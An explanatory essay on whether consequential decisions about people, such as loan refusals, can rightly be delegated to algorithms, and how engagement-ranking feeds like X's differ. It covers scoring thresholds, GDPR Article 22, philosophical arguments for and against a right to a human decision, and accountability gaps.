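# Delegating consequential decisions about people to automated systems, and whether ranking algorithms differ in kind

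## What is an automated decision about a person, and what does a ranking system do instead?

An automated decision is an outcome for a particular person that a system determines without meaningful human judgement on the case. For example, software might turn down a loan application, suspend a ride-hailing driver, or reject a job candidate before anyone has opened the file. Such a decision is consequential when it changes someone's access to money, work, housing, care, liberty or a similar good. The person it concerns is the decision subject.

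Ranking systems choose which posts, videos or products billions of people see, and in what order, rather than who gets a loan or a job. Social media platforms mostly use engagement ranking, which orders items for each viewer by how likely that viewer is to click, watch, reply or otherwise react. Lawyers and philosophers developed their objections to machine judgement largely with credit, jobs and court sentences in mind. Critics now make similar complaints about feeds, and whether those complaints still apply depends a good deal on how each kind of system works.

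### How a score becomes a refusal

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on machine learning and fairness, distinguishes three ways to automate a decision. An agency may write software that applies rules officials have already written, such as the rules for who qualifies for a benefit. A system may imitate judgements that people used to make informally, such as the grading of essays. Or a system may learn from past records which features predict an outcome and decide on that basis, as when a lender grants credit according to how similar borrowers repaid. Much of the moral argument concerns this predictive kind, in which no official wrote the rule applied to the applicant.

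A lender needs a threshold as well as a score, because a prediction alone does not refuse anyone. The score is a predicted number about a person, in this case the chance that an applicant will default. A model calculates it by comparing the applicant's income, debts and payment history with those of earlier borrowers. If the model is well calibrated, about 15 in every 100 applicants with a score of 15% will default. The threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no.

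Suppose the lender gains 100 on every loan that the borrower repays and loses 800 on every default. Write p for the applicant's chance of default. The lender can then expect

100 × (1 − p) − 800 × p = 100 − 900p

from the loan, which is zero when p equals 100/900, or about 11%. An applicant who scores 5% is worth an expected 55 and gets the money. An applicant who scores 15% would cost the lender an expected 35, so the software sends a refusal.

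The 11% cut-off comes from the lender's gains and losses, not from any information about the applicant. If a default cost only 400, the cut-off would move to 100/500, or 20%, and the applicant at 15% would get the loan on the same file. The lender can also refuse the loan without concluding that this person will default, since about 85 of every 100 people who score 15% would repay. It refuses all 100 because the score can't show which of them would repay, and lending to everyone would lose 12,000 on the 15 defaults while earning only 8,500 on the 85 good loans.

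A loan officer may review the score before the applicant gets an answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In lending, "15% risk" is a prediction. "Refuse" is a recommendation if an officer can overrule it, and a decision if the software sends the refusal letter by itself. The model and the score could be identical in both cases.

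### How a feed gets its order

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes recommender systems as selecting, filtering and personalising content, often without a request from the user, whereas a search engine responds to a query. Working without a query is clearly useful for news, because nobody can search for an event they have not heard of.

A platform holds far more items than anyone could look at, so the system begins by gathering candidates to rank. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this process through the code that X, formerly Twitter, published in 2025. Each time a user opened the main feed, For You, the system collected about 1,700 posts from accounts the user followed and accounts they didn't. A model then estimated how likely that user was to react to each post in each of 15 ways, such as liking, replying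 to or reposting it. The system multiplied each probability by a weight, added up the results for each post, and ranked the posts by their totals after some further adjustments.

The estimates rest mainly on people's past behaviour. According to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026), Facebook infers users' interests from thousands of signals, including what they like, comment on and watch. In the same announcement, Meta introduced a way for users to type what they want more or less of, which the ranking considers alongside their behaviour.

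Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. For one viewer, the model estimates that post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has an 8% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply.

Post A: 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30

Post B: 1 × 0.08 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.58

Post B ranks first, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it as post A. Lowering the weight of a reply to 3 would tie the posts at 0.23, and lowering it further would put post A first, even though the posts, the viewer and the predictions would be the same.

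Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* Estimating how users will react is forecasting, while deciding how much each reaction is worth is the platform's judgement. Lending is similar, in that the default risk is a forecast and the approval threshold reflects what a default costs the lender. Better data cannot settle the value of a reaction or the threshold for a loan, because these express what the operator wants.

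The weighted sum also lets any reaction make up for the lack of any other at a fixed rate, a property Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. In the example, ten extra percentage points of likes add as much to the score as one extra point of replies. The sum has no term for why a person reacts, so a furious reply counts as much as a grateful one. The Standard's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), an explainer on social media feeds, likewise says that the prediction is about what people will engage with, whether they like it or it riles them.

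### What X's published code shows

Platforms usually keep their ranking formulas secret. X has published parts of its own several times, but the level of detail has varied widely. The 2023 release gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of zero, because X set the working values elsewhere. Readers could therefore see which reactions the system predicted, but not which of them raised a post's ranking.

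That changed on 13 August 2026, when X released its production ranking code together with working weights. Antipov (2026) examines the weights in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"). A like still counted 0.5, while a reply had dropped to 5, which happens to give the same one-to-ten ratio as the example above. Quoting a post with a comment also counted 5. Copying a post's link to share it elsewhere counted 20, the most of any ordinary reaction.

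X has kept adjusting these numbers. The most recent published release dates from late November or early December 2026. Mick, an outside user who follows the releases, compared it with what came before in a thread titled *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, latest release |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
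| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

The negative weight on reports multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports other people have filed. After the August release, people began to repeat that a single report wipes out 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this, Antipov writes. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the August weights add 0.05 to the post's score for the like and subtract about 0.023, a little under half as much, for the report.

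The order depends on more than the summed scores. In the August configuration, X multiplied the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, marked down repeated appearances by one author, and moved some new posts by little-known authors up towards fifteenth or sixteenth place. It also removed some posts outright, including any older than 48 hours. Posts with certain safety labels, such as those for spam or malicious links, could remain visible to the author's followers while the system stopped recommending them to strangers. A ranking system therefore also applies some yes-or-no cut-offs to people's posts.

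The public code omits parts of the system. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post might break the rules. X said spammers and other bad actors could exploit them. Mick found a smaller omission. The latest release includes labels for posts that fish for replies, and according to X's description, predicted replies do not count for a post with that label. But the public code is missing one of the switches that would put this rule into effect. Mick thinks the rule is probably live but could not confirm it.

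Any table of weights also goes out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted, about the 2023 release, that platforms adjust their formulas often and that Twitter had already updated the published file once. The penalty for "not interested" changed four times between August and the latest release. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced a model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and another that searches for posts people read to the end. X did not disclose how much these count relative to likes and replies. The numbers matter less here than the structure, which has stayed the same from 2023 through every later set of weights. The system predicts the viewer's reactions, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results.

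### Who acts on the output

Both mechanisms use records of past behaviour to produce probabilities about an individual, then combine these with values that the operator has chosen. They differ in the last step. The lender's software decides the application by comparing the applicant with a cut-off, while the ranking software compares items with one another and shows the viewer a list. The viewer can scroll past the top item, search for something else or put the phone away.

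*Categorizing Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Fabbri and Salgado, builds on this difference by classifying systems according to who decides whether to follow the output and who bears the consequences. If one person does both, the system is a recommender, as when a YouTube user picks a video from a list and watches it. If a professional decides and someone else bears the consequences, the system is decision support, as when a judge consults a score for the risk of reoffending before passing sentence. If the output takes effect on a person with no human in between, it is automated decision-making. The paper's example is the British algorithm that assigned A-level grades, on which university admission depends, when the pandemic prevented exams in 2020. The same advice can change category with its setting. Advice about a safe heart rate is a recommendation when a runner reads it on a watch,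 and decision support when a surgeon uses it for a patient under anaesthesia.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung similarly distinguishes systems that decide from systems that guide a person's own decision. For the viewer, a ranking is a guiding system. Its effect on the viewer is called exposure-shaping, which means changing what people are shown, and so what they are likely to think or do, while leaving the choice to them. The loan applicant has no comparable choice, because she can apply to another lender but cannot disregard the refusal.

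Fabbri and Salgado's scheme works well for viewers but less well for the ranked, the people whose posts, profiles or goods the system puts in order. The ranked include the person who wrote post A, the seller whose goods appear on page nine and the job-seeker whose profile recruiters scroll through. Stray and colleagues count content producers among those a recommender must serve, alongside users, platforms and even non-users. The ranked do not choose whether to follow the ranking, yet they bear a good part of its consequences. Their position looks more like that of a job applicant than that of a YouTube user picking a video, although no single cut-off may ever have rejected them.

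### The zone that European law reserves for human decisions

European law has held for decades that some decisions about people should not rest on a machine alone. The idea goes back to the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, which barred courts from basing any ruling that assessed a person's conduct on an automated profile of that person's character. Public authorities and private parties could use such a profile, but not as the sole ground for a decision.

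The European Union adopted a version of the rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct, if the decision had legal effects for them or significantly affected them. The article made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised.

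The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and its Article 22 now contains the rule. It applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Even then, an organisation may go ahead if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

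Over those forty years, the criteria for applying the rule changed. The French lawmakers of 1978 were concerned with appraisals of human conduct by means of a profile. The directive kept evaluation as a criterion and added a requirement about the decision's effect on the person. Article 22 mentions profiling only as something that automated processing may include, and whether the article applies now depends mostly on how much the outcome matters to the person.

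The refused loan meets both conditions. A feed meets the one about automation, since no employee reviews how it orders 1,700 candidate posts for one viewer on one morning. It is harder to say whether a feed meets the condition about effect. One morning's ordering changes very little for the viewer, though the effects add up over years and across a population. For an author whose posts stop reaching strangers, the effect may be large, and nobody may ever have announced a decision. Do the objections to automated loan refusals also apply to automated systems that determine what people see, or who sees their posts?

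## Is it wrong to let a machine judge a person even when it judges accurately?

Many complaints about automated decisions concern mistakes, such as a background check that confuses two people with the same name. Better data or a better model would fix such mistakes. But some critics hold that a machine's judgement can wrong a person even when it is accurate, so greater accuracy would not remove their objection.

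The loan applicant with a score of 15% is a good test case. Her file contains no errors, the model is well calibrated, and the software refuses her because her score is above the lender's cut-off of about 11%. Suppose, too, that she would have defaulted, although nobody could have known that at the time. The refusal is then correct, so if the lender has wronged her, the wrong must lie in how it reached the decision.

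Legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the most systematic reply to these critics in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He asks what could justify a right to have a person decide after a machine has classified someone. He focuses on that stage because people already choose every system's data and target, so almost any system would satisfy a right to some human involvement. Huq considers four possible grounds: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the procedure itself, and the effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right.

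Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* covers governments' use of algorithms and leaves out private uses, partly because they vary so much. A bank usually owes an applicant less than a state owes a citizen, so an objection that fails against a welfare office is unlikely to succeed against a bank, and one that holds for a criminal court may not apply to lending.

### Tasks that computers should not have

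Joseph Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. In a 1976 book, he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. *Judging Computation* quotes his argument that they "ought not be given such tasks", even if they sometimes got the answer right. He thought that a computer would reach even a correct answer on grounds that no human being should accept. His objection would therefore still apply if machines learned to judge well, unlike the common sceptical claim that they can't.

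Weizenbaum relied on a distinction between deciding and choosing, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle reduce to code. Choosing rests on judgement, which takes in emotions and other things that can't be expressed as numbers. He argued that some questions about people call for a choice, and that computers will always lack the compassion and wisdom to make one. He also worried about how the habit of calculation affects the people who adopt it. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers had amplified older pressures towards a rationalistic view of society and a mechanistic image of human beings.

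It is hard to say which tasks should be forbidden. Weizenbaum proposed two tests for scientific work that should not go ahead, but the education writer Stephen Downes finds them weaker than Weizenbaum's general case for moral limits on science. One test was disgust, and his example was a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. The other was whether the work would have irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, and his example was automatic speech recognition. People now routinely dictate messages to their phones. That doesn't prove the side effects were harmless, but a test that forbids speech recognition would also forbid most technologies people use.

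Lending may not call for a choice in Weizenbaum's sense. Estimating the chance of default is nearly pure calculation. Setting the cut-off does involve judgement, but the lender's managers do that before the applicant arrives. Weizenbaum's own examples, the courtroom and the psychiatrist's office, concern a person's freedom and mind, where the need for wisdom is much more plausible. To extend his objection to loans, someone would have to explain why calculation is an unacceptable basis for judging a person. Later critics have suggested several reasons.

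### Judging one person by the records of others

One suggestion is that statistical judgement fails to treat people as individuals. The applicant's 15% comes from the records of earlier borrowers who resembled her, so in a sense she is penalised for what strangers did. The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), writes that she herself deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She objects to a system judging her by her postcode or her parents' actions, and adds that probability gives no information about any individual case.

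Huq traces the demand to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court drew on the same tradition in 2006 when it struck down a provision that let the state shoot down hijacked planes in some circumstances. The court held that the state may not treat people as objects. Huq also thinks this idea underlies the GDPR's mention of profiling.

Susienka overstates her point about probability. If one applicant has a 2% chance of default and another has a 40% chance, a lender who knows this knows something relevant about each of them. People also generalise when they judge. A loan officer who worries about three missed payments has learned from other borrowers what missed payments tend to mean. A ban on generalising would rule out judging people from experience as well as from statistics.

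Huq cites a more workable standard from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, under which treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. An algorithm can meet that standard, but it can also fall short while its scores remain accurate overall. Suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants who score 15% have just signed a contract for a better job, and the application form has no question about this. One of those 20 would default, and so would 14 of the other 80. The total is still 15, so the model remains perfectly calibrated. But the lender refuses all 20, even though their default risk is only 5%, far below the cut-off, and it could expect to earn 55 on each of them.

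Those 20 people have a real complaint, and the lender's own policy supports it. A person who read the job contract could fix the problem, but so could an extra question on the form. Once the model uses all the information reasonably available, the objector would have to argue that other people's records should not count at all, and that rule would make it nearly impossible to lend to strangers.

Judgements about the past raise a different problem, which Huq explains with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner is out and believes, based on the odds, that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen turns out not to have been blue, the owner was just unlucky, but the friend has reason to doubt her eyesight. Her evidence depended on the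 screen's colour, while the owner's would have been the same whatever the colour was.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, whom Huq follows here, argue that if a court punishes people on the odds alone, the punishment will not deter anyone, because a person faces the same odds whether or not she commits the offence. Huq accepts that this counts against using population statistics to settle who did what, but he doubts that it gives the individual a complaint, since the interest in deterrence belongs to the state. That conclusion seems too hasty, because an honest person also has an interest in living where her honesty affects how officials treat her.

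The loan refusal is based on a prediction and doesn't accuse the applicant of anything. But if the software turned her down because people with her profile often lie about their income, she would face an accusation based on evidence that would be the same even if she had told the truth. The demand for individual treatment is strongest in cases like that, which are less common than the slogan suggests. According to Huq, most of the algorithms that governments use on individuals make predictions.

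### Reasons that a person can understand and use

Kate Vredenburgh has defended a right to explanation because people need reasons in order to speak up for themselves within institutions. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a chapter of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), reach a similar conclusion from autonomy, which means governing one's life by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. This requires information, both to act effectively on one's values (practical agency) and to understand one's situation and decide what to make of it (cognitive agency). They borrow Thomas Hill's observation that even a kind lie wrongs the person deceived by hiding how things stand, whether or not it changes what she does. Withholding information can have the same effect.

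They illustrate the claim with two background checks. The Red Cross turned down Catherine Taylor of Arkansas for a job because a ChoicePoint report included a methamphetamine charge against an Illinois woman with the same name. ChoicePoint had Taylor's address and Social Security number, which would have distinguished the two women, but its "instant" product did not use them. At least ten other companies also had wrong information about her.

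Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident in 2015 left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. The manager of her apartment complex ran a check with a product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. The report gave no details, so the manager turned him down without knowing what he had supposedly done, and his mother could not dispute the record because nobody would tell her what was in it.

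Both reports were wrong, so neither case alone can show what a lender owes someone after an accurate decision. But the claim from cognitive agency doesn't depend on an error. Rubel and colleagues hold that people have a claim to information about any decision system that affects a significant part of their lives. Other considerations can outweigh this claim, but it is stronger when the system's decisions are presented as based on things the person is responsible for.

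The loan applicant qualifies on both counts, since credit matters to her and the lender treats her payment history as a record of her conduct. The lender should tell her at least that software scored her, which factors mattered most and what the system's important limitations are. Practical agency also requires information she can act on, such as that paying off 3,000 of card debt would bring her score under 11%. On this argument, a correct refusal wrongs her if it comes without reasons but not if it comes with usable ones, and those reasons need not come from a human being. Huq notes that the best explanation of one program's output may come from another program.

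In *Inscrutable processes*, Marinus Ferreira doubts that people need to understand the decisions that affect them. They constantly rely on reasoning they can't follow or check, as patients do with doctors. He calls this a division of deliberative labour, and his examples include a bank manager who decides on a loan. A small child avoids a burn by obeying her parents and staying away from the stove, even if she doesn't know how hot it gets.

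This is a good answer for the child and the patient, because the parents and the doctor are trying to protect them. Ferreira assumes that the process serves the purposes people use it for, and in lending those purposes are mostly the lender's. The applicant may well be better off without a loan she could not repay. But if the lender gives no reasons, she cannot tell whether the refusal protected her or only the bank.

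Huq has two replies to the demand for reasons. The first is that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case or a police officer stops someone in the street. But the fact that states often ignore the demand doesn't show that the demand is mistaken. The second, stronger reply is that machine decisions do rest on reasons, which their designers supplied in advance when they chose what to predict and from which data. Those reasons explain why a lender uses a particular model, but a rejected applicant wants to know what in her file led to the refusal.

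People may also want to put their own reasons to whoever decides. Huq objects that this often achieves less than promised. If the rules fix in advance which facts count, a new fact changes nothing. He also imagines a group of undeserving "Elizabeth Taylors" who appeal alongside people like Catherine Taylor, and suspects that wealth and education are better predictors of who complains than the merits are. In the test case, the applicant has nothing to add that would alter the result, but she could still want to take part.

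Huq doesn't think participation is valuable enough in itself to support a right. He reads even the American right to a lawyer as mostly protecting a defendant's choice of who will speak for him. He also questions the assumption that people feel more respected by a human decision-maker. A welfare claimant may have to watch a hurried stranger who dislikes her go through her failings. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, have said that it is easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Huq calls the demand for human review little more than an aesthetic preference. His examples show that human contact can humiliate, but they don't settle what an institution owes to someone who knows this and still wants a hearing.

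### A judge who could be in the applicant's place

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give another reason for wanting a human judge, which they call role-reversibility. They argue that people who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be a defendant herself, but a computer runs no such risk, however good its verdicts are. The argument rests on an idea about equality, that citizens may hold power over one another only on terms that apply to them as well.

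Susienka makes a related point about shared vulnerability. Computers have no bodies like ours, no emotions and no self-awareness, and she thinks people need all three to feel compassion and to express real recognition of someone else. A judge who imposes a long sentence can imagine what those years would be like because she could lose them too.

The idea of reversibility is hard to apply to a bank. A loan officer may have a mortgage of her own, so she and the applicant could in principle change places. But it is the bank that refuses the loan, and the bank will never apply for a personal loan, while its well-paid directors are unlikely ever to score 15%. Reversibility would not change the result either, since an officer who had once been refused credit would still have to apply the cut-off. A defender could answer that exposure matters most when people set the rules, because lenders who live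 under similar cut-offs have a reason to choose them carefully. That may be true, but automating individual refusals does not change how exposed those rule-makers are.

The argument is more persuasive for a criminal verdict than for a refusal of credit, which condemns nobody. Jurors speak for the community, so a guilty verdict is a condemnation by fellow citizens.

### Mercy and moral weight

Susienka's main argument is that a decision-maker owes a person recognition respect at the moment of decision. She takes this idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that such respect is due to people simply because they are human moral agents. To show it, she argues, someone has to bear the moral weight of a life-changing decision by making it as their own, in full knowledge of what it will do to this person's life. A doctor who merely reports a computer's conclusion doesn't do this, and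 the computer can't, because it has no responsibilities to take up. The patient is therefore denied this respect even if human experts would have agreed with the computer every time.

The people who hand over the decision lose something as well. Susienka follows the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that a democracy needs citizens with a sense of effective responsibility for their society. People who no longer make hard judgements may lose the ability to make them. They also lose an opportunity to doubt the law, because someone who has to apply a harsh law to an actual defendant may start to question whether it is good.

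Little of this applies to the loan. Susienka limits her claim to high-stakes decisions, and her main examples are relationships that already carry special duties, such as a judge's with a defendant. A lender has no comparable duty to a stranger who applies online. She leaves the exact boundary to public debate and accepts that automation will sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered from biased officials may prefer a machine. Within that boundary she wants a right to a human decision. (She lists Huq among the advocates of such a right, which is the position he argues against.)

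Other philosophers make the more general claim that machines cannot act for moral reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, on whom Susienka draws, hold in their work on autonomous weapons that moral judgement requires capacities such as moral imagination, which a machine could not have even in principle. Even if they are right, this makes little difference to the applicant, because a conscientious loan officer would refuse her for the same commercial reason as the software.

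Mercy is a separate matter because it can change the outcome. Huq argues briefly that mercy is a poor foundation for a right, since it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. This argument has a gap, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon would still have a complaint if the state abolished every office that could grant one. People can reasonably want to be judged by someone capable of mercy without claiming that they are owed mercy.

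Huq's evidence about discretion is a bigger problem for defenders of mercy. Starting in 2005, the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which had worked as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Discretion lets judges be harsh as well as merciful, and they may use it unevenly.

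Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), are more tolerant of inconsistency. They point out that people have disagreed since antiquity about whether to apply the law rigidly or make exceptions out of compassion or justice, and that no measure of performance can resolve the dispute. Machines are good at consistency but struggle to make exceptions. A designer could add a hardship rule to the software, but that would be one more rule, and it would not help applicants whose hardship the designer had not anticipated.

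Mercy has little place in a lending decision. It softens a penalty or other burden that a person would otherwise have to bear, and the applicant has done nothing to deserve a penalty. Lending to her anyway would be generous, but it would cost the lender an expected 35 and might leave her with a debt she couldn't pay. Mercy would matter more a year later, if she had the loan, fell behind and had to ask for more time.

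### A right to a better machine

Two of Huq's four grounds remain. One is accuracy, which can't help the applicant in the test case but matters to Huq's overall argument. He observes that the law does not promise anyone a correct result. Even under the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, courts will convict some innocent people, and the system is required only to keep such errors rare. If machines make fewer errors than people on the same task, a right to a human decision would tend to produce more wrong decisions overall.

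The last ground is the effect on society. Human involvement slows the use of power, and Huq grants that this could matter in cases like armed drones, where removing people might lead to many more strikes. People may also come to trust machines too much. Machine learning favours organisations that are already powerful, because they have the data and the computers. And the law might stop developing if nobody had the discretion to apply it in new ways.

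Huq takes these worries seriously but considers an individual right a poor remedy, because it would depend on scattered people, often under pressure, deciding to use it. With privacy, people who can control their data often give it up for small rewards. Regular audits would guard against over-reliance more dependably, and governments could tackle concentrated power directly.

That is a sensible argument about remedies. But Huq asks whether the law should grant a right, and a practice can be wrong even where a right against it would do little good. For example, his reasons for preferring audits to individual appeals don't address the complaint about unexplained refusals.

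Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. He means more than statistical calibration. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. He also wants the right to cover due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves the details for other work. In his view, officials should not use machines at all where data are lacking, where nothing measurable represents what matters (as critics say of software that rates teachers), or where the decision has an ethical component.

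The administrative law scholar Cary Coglianese endorses this position in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He thinks people should ask for better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and predicts they may one day demand machines. He points out that eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used the tool are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. This suggests that people don't always miss having a human decide, but the evidence comes from a marketplace for goods, where users chose the platform and usually have little at stake.

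Solove and Matsumi reject the comparison both men rely on, in which machines make the same decisions as people but with fewer mistakes. They argue that turning a decision into something a machine can make changes the decision. Facts expressed as numbers crowd out other facts. Many decisions also have no correct answer to measure accuracy against. A program can estimate whether an offender will commit another crime, but it can't determine whether that should affect the sentence, or by how much.

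They also quote Huq's own concession that machines are not yet suited to decisions with ethical components, and this is their strongest point against him. If most important decisions about people have an ethical component, his exception rules out most of the decisions he meant to open to machines.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to lending, because a default either happens or it doesn't, and whoever sets the cut-off decides the ethical question of whether to lend to people with a 15% risk. Two of Solove and Matsumi's warnings still apply. First, attention drifts towards whatever the algorithm measures, so a lender with an excellent default model may stop asking whether anything besides default should count. Second, using one model at scale repeats its mistakes. Ten loan officers with different habits will make different mistakes, so an applicant refused by one may get a loan from another.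 If every lender bought the same model, they would all refuse the 20 people with new job contracts.

### The clerk with a scorecard

A clerk could make the same decisions without a computer. She would look up each applicant's income, debts and payment history on a printed card, add up the points and refuse everyone below the pass mark. She would have no discretion and would turn down exactly the people the software turned down.

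The demand for individual treatment applies fully to the clerk. The lender worked out the points from other borrowers' records, and the card may have no line for a new job contract. Weizenbaum's objection also applies, since she calculates and does not choose. He would probably have accepted this, because he thought computers had strengthened existing pressures. The card leaves no more room for mercy than the software does, and if she follows it without thinking about the applicant, nobody bears the moral weight of the refusal either. Susienka herself describes the danger as turning grave moments into "merely bureaucratic affairs".

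The claim to reasons applies to any institution that refuses people without explanation. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not unique to algorithms, but they think algorithms make the problem worse. People have long experience of how officials go wrong and some sense of what to do about it, but they lack both with software. A printed card is also easier to read than a model with thousands of variables. A lender could remove much of that difference by using a model as simple as the card and showing it to applicants.

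Only role-reversibility clearly separates the clerk from the software, because the clerk might need a loan one day and the software never will. But this distinction seems misplaced. The clerk cannot act on what her own experience has taught her, so the applicant gains very little from having her there. Defenders of role-reversibility can explain the value of a human judge only if the judge has some discretion, and a bureaucracy that runs on fixed rules does not allow any.

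Most of these arguments are therefore against judgement by fixed rule, whether a person or a machine applies it. That doesn't justify using machines, since bureaucracies may have been wronging people in this way for a long time. Automation also removes informal help that the rules don't mention. A clerk who is supposed to have no discretion can still notice the job contract in an applicant's hand and take it to the manager.

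## Who answers for a decision that no person made?

An applicant refused by a clerk can ask for a reason or ask to see the manager. If software sends the refusal, she may not be able to reach anyone who knows the reason. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze quotes a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which states that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. Goetze adds that better accuracy wouldn't solve the problem, because even the best system will sometimes do harm and someone should have to account for it.

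"Accountable" can mean blameworthy, legally liable or answerable, so the claim that automation destroys accountability is unclear unless it specifies which is meant. Blame is a moral judgement that someone acted badly. Legal liability is a duty to pay or to put things right, which the law can impose even on people who did nothing wrong. Answerability is a duty to give the reasons for an outcome to others who ask. One can be present without another. A lender might compensate an applicant under a settlement without explaining its decision. A branch manager might have to explain a refusal she had no part in and deserves no blame for. A programmer who released a model he knew to be faulty deserves blame even if the software licence protects his employer from every claim.

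### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits them for systems that learn from data.

The barrier of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to attribute responsibility to any of them. In lending, one company collects payment histories and another trains the model. The bank's risk team picks the cut-off, and someone else designs an application form that doesn't ask whether the applicant has a new job. Each contribution may be small and fairly reasonable. A ranking involves even more people, since viewers' clicks help determine it.

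Nissenbaum called another barrier "bugs", meaning the habit of dismissing errors as unavoidable in software. Large programs always contain errors, but a particular error may still have been preventable. ChoicePoint, for instance, already held the data that would have cleared Catherine Taylor.

People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral actor. An employee who says "the system turned you down" may be telling the truth, but the applicant doesn't learn who set the system up. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies own and profit from their products while disclaiming responsibility for them, often in terms of service that customers accept with a click.

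These barriers cause different problems. The problem of many hands mainly makes blame harder to assign, and ownership without liability blocks legal claims. Scapegoating mainly harms answerability, because people who blame the computer stop explaining the decision. Even if a legislature abolished every liability waiver, applicants might still get no explanation.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) traces the barriers to the way companies produce software and build it into institutions, and to the mystique around computers, rather than to anything inherent in software. If that is right, organisations could remove much of the problem without changing any code. For example, a lender could print on each refusal letter the name of a manager who has the model's main reasons and must discuss them with the applicant.

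### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical claim in 2004. He argued that machines which learn can cause harm for which no human is responsible at all, however well everyone keeps records. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had control over what produced it (the control condition) and was in a position to foresee it (the foresight condition).
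2. When a system learns its own rules from data and acts without anyone's approval, nobody controls or can foresee its particular outputs.
3. So no person is responsible for those outputs.
4. The system isn't responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible for the harm these outputs do.

The second premise is the doubtful one. It is plausible for a single output but much less so for a pattern of outputs. The lender can't tell which applicants it is refusing wrongly, but it knows from its own model that most of those who score 15% would have repaid. It chose the cut-off knowing this, and it could change it. Similarly, a bottler who knows that one bottle in a thousand will explode is still to blame when one does, even if he didn't know which one it would be.

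There could still be a responsibility gap when a system fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect after careful testing. Such cases probably exist, but they are far fewer than the decisions made by machine learning, and a company that skipped the testing can't count its own failures among them.

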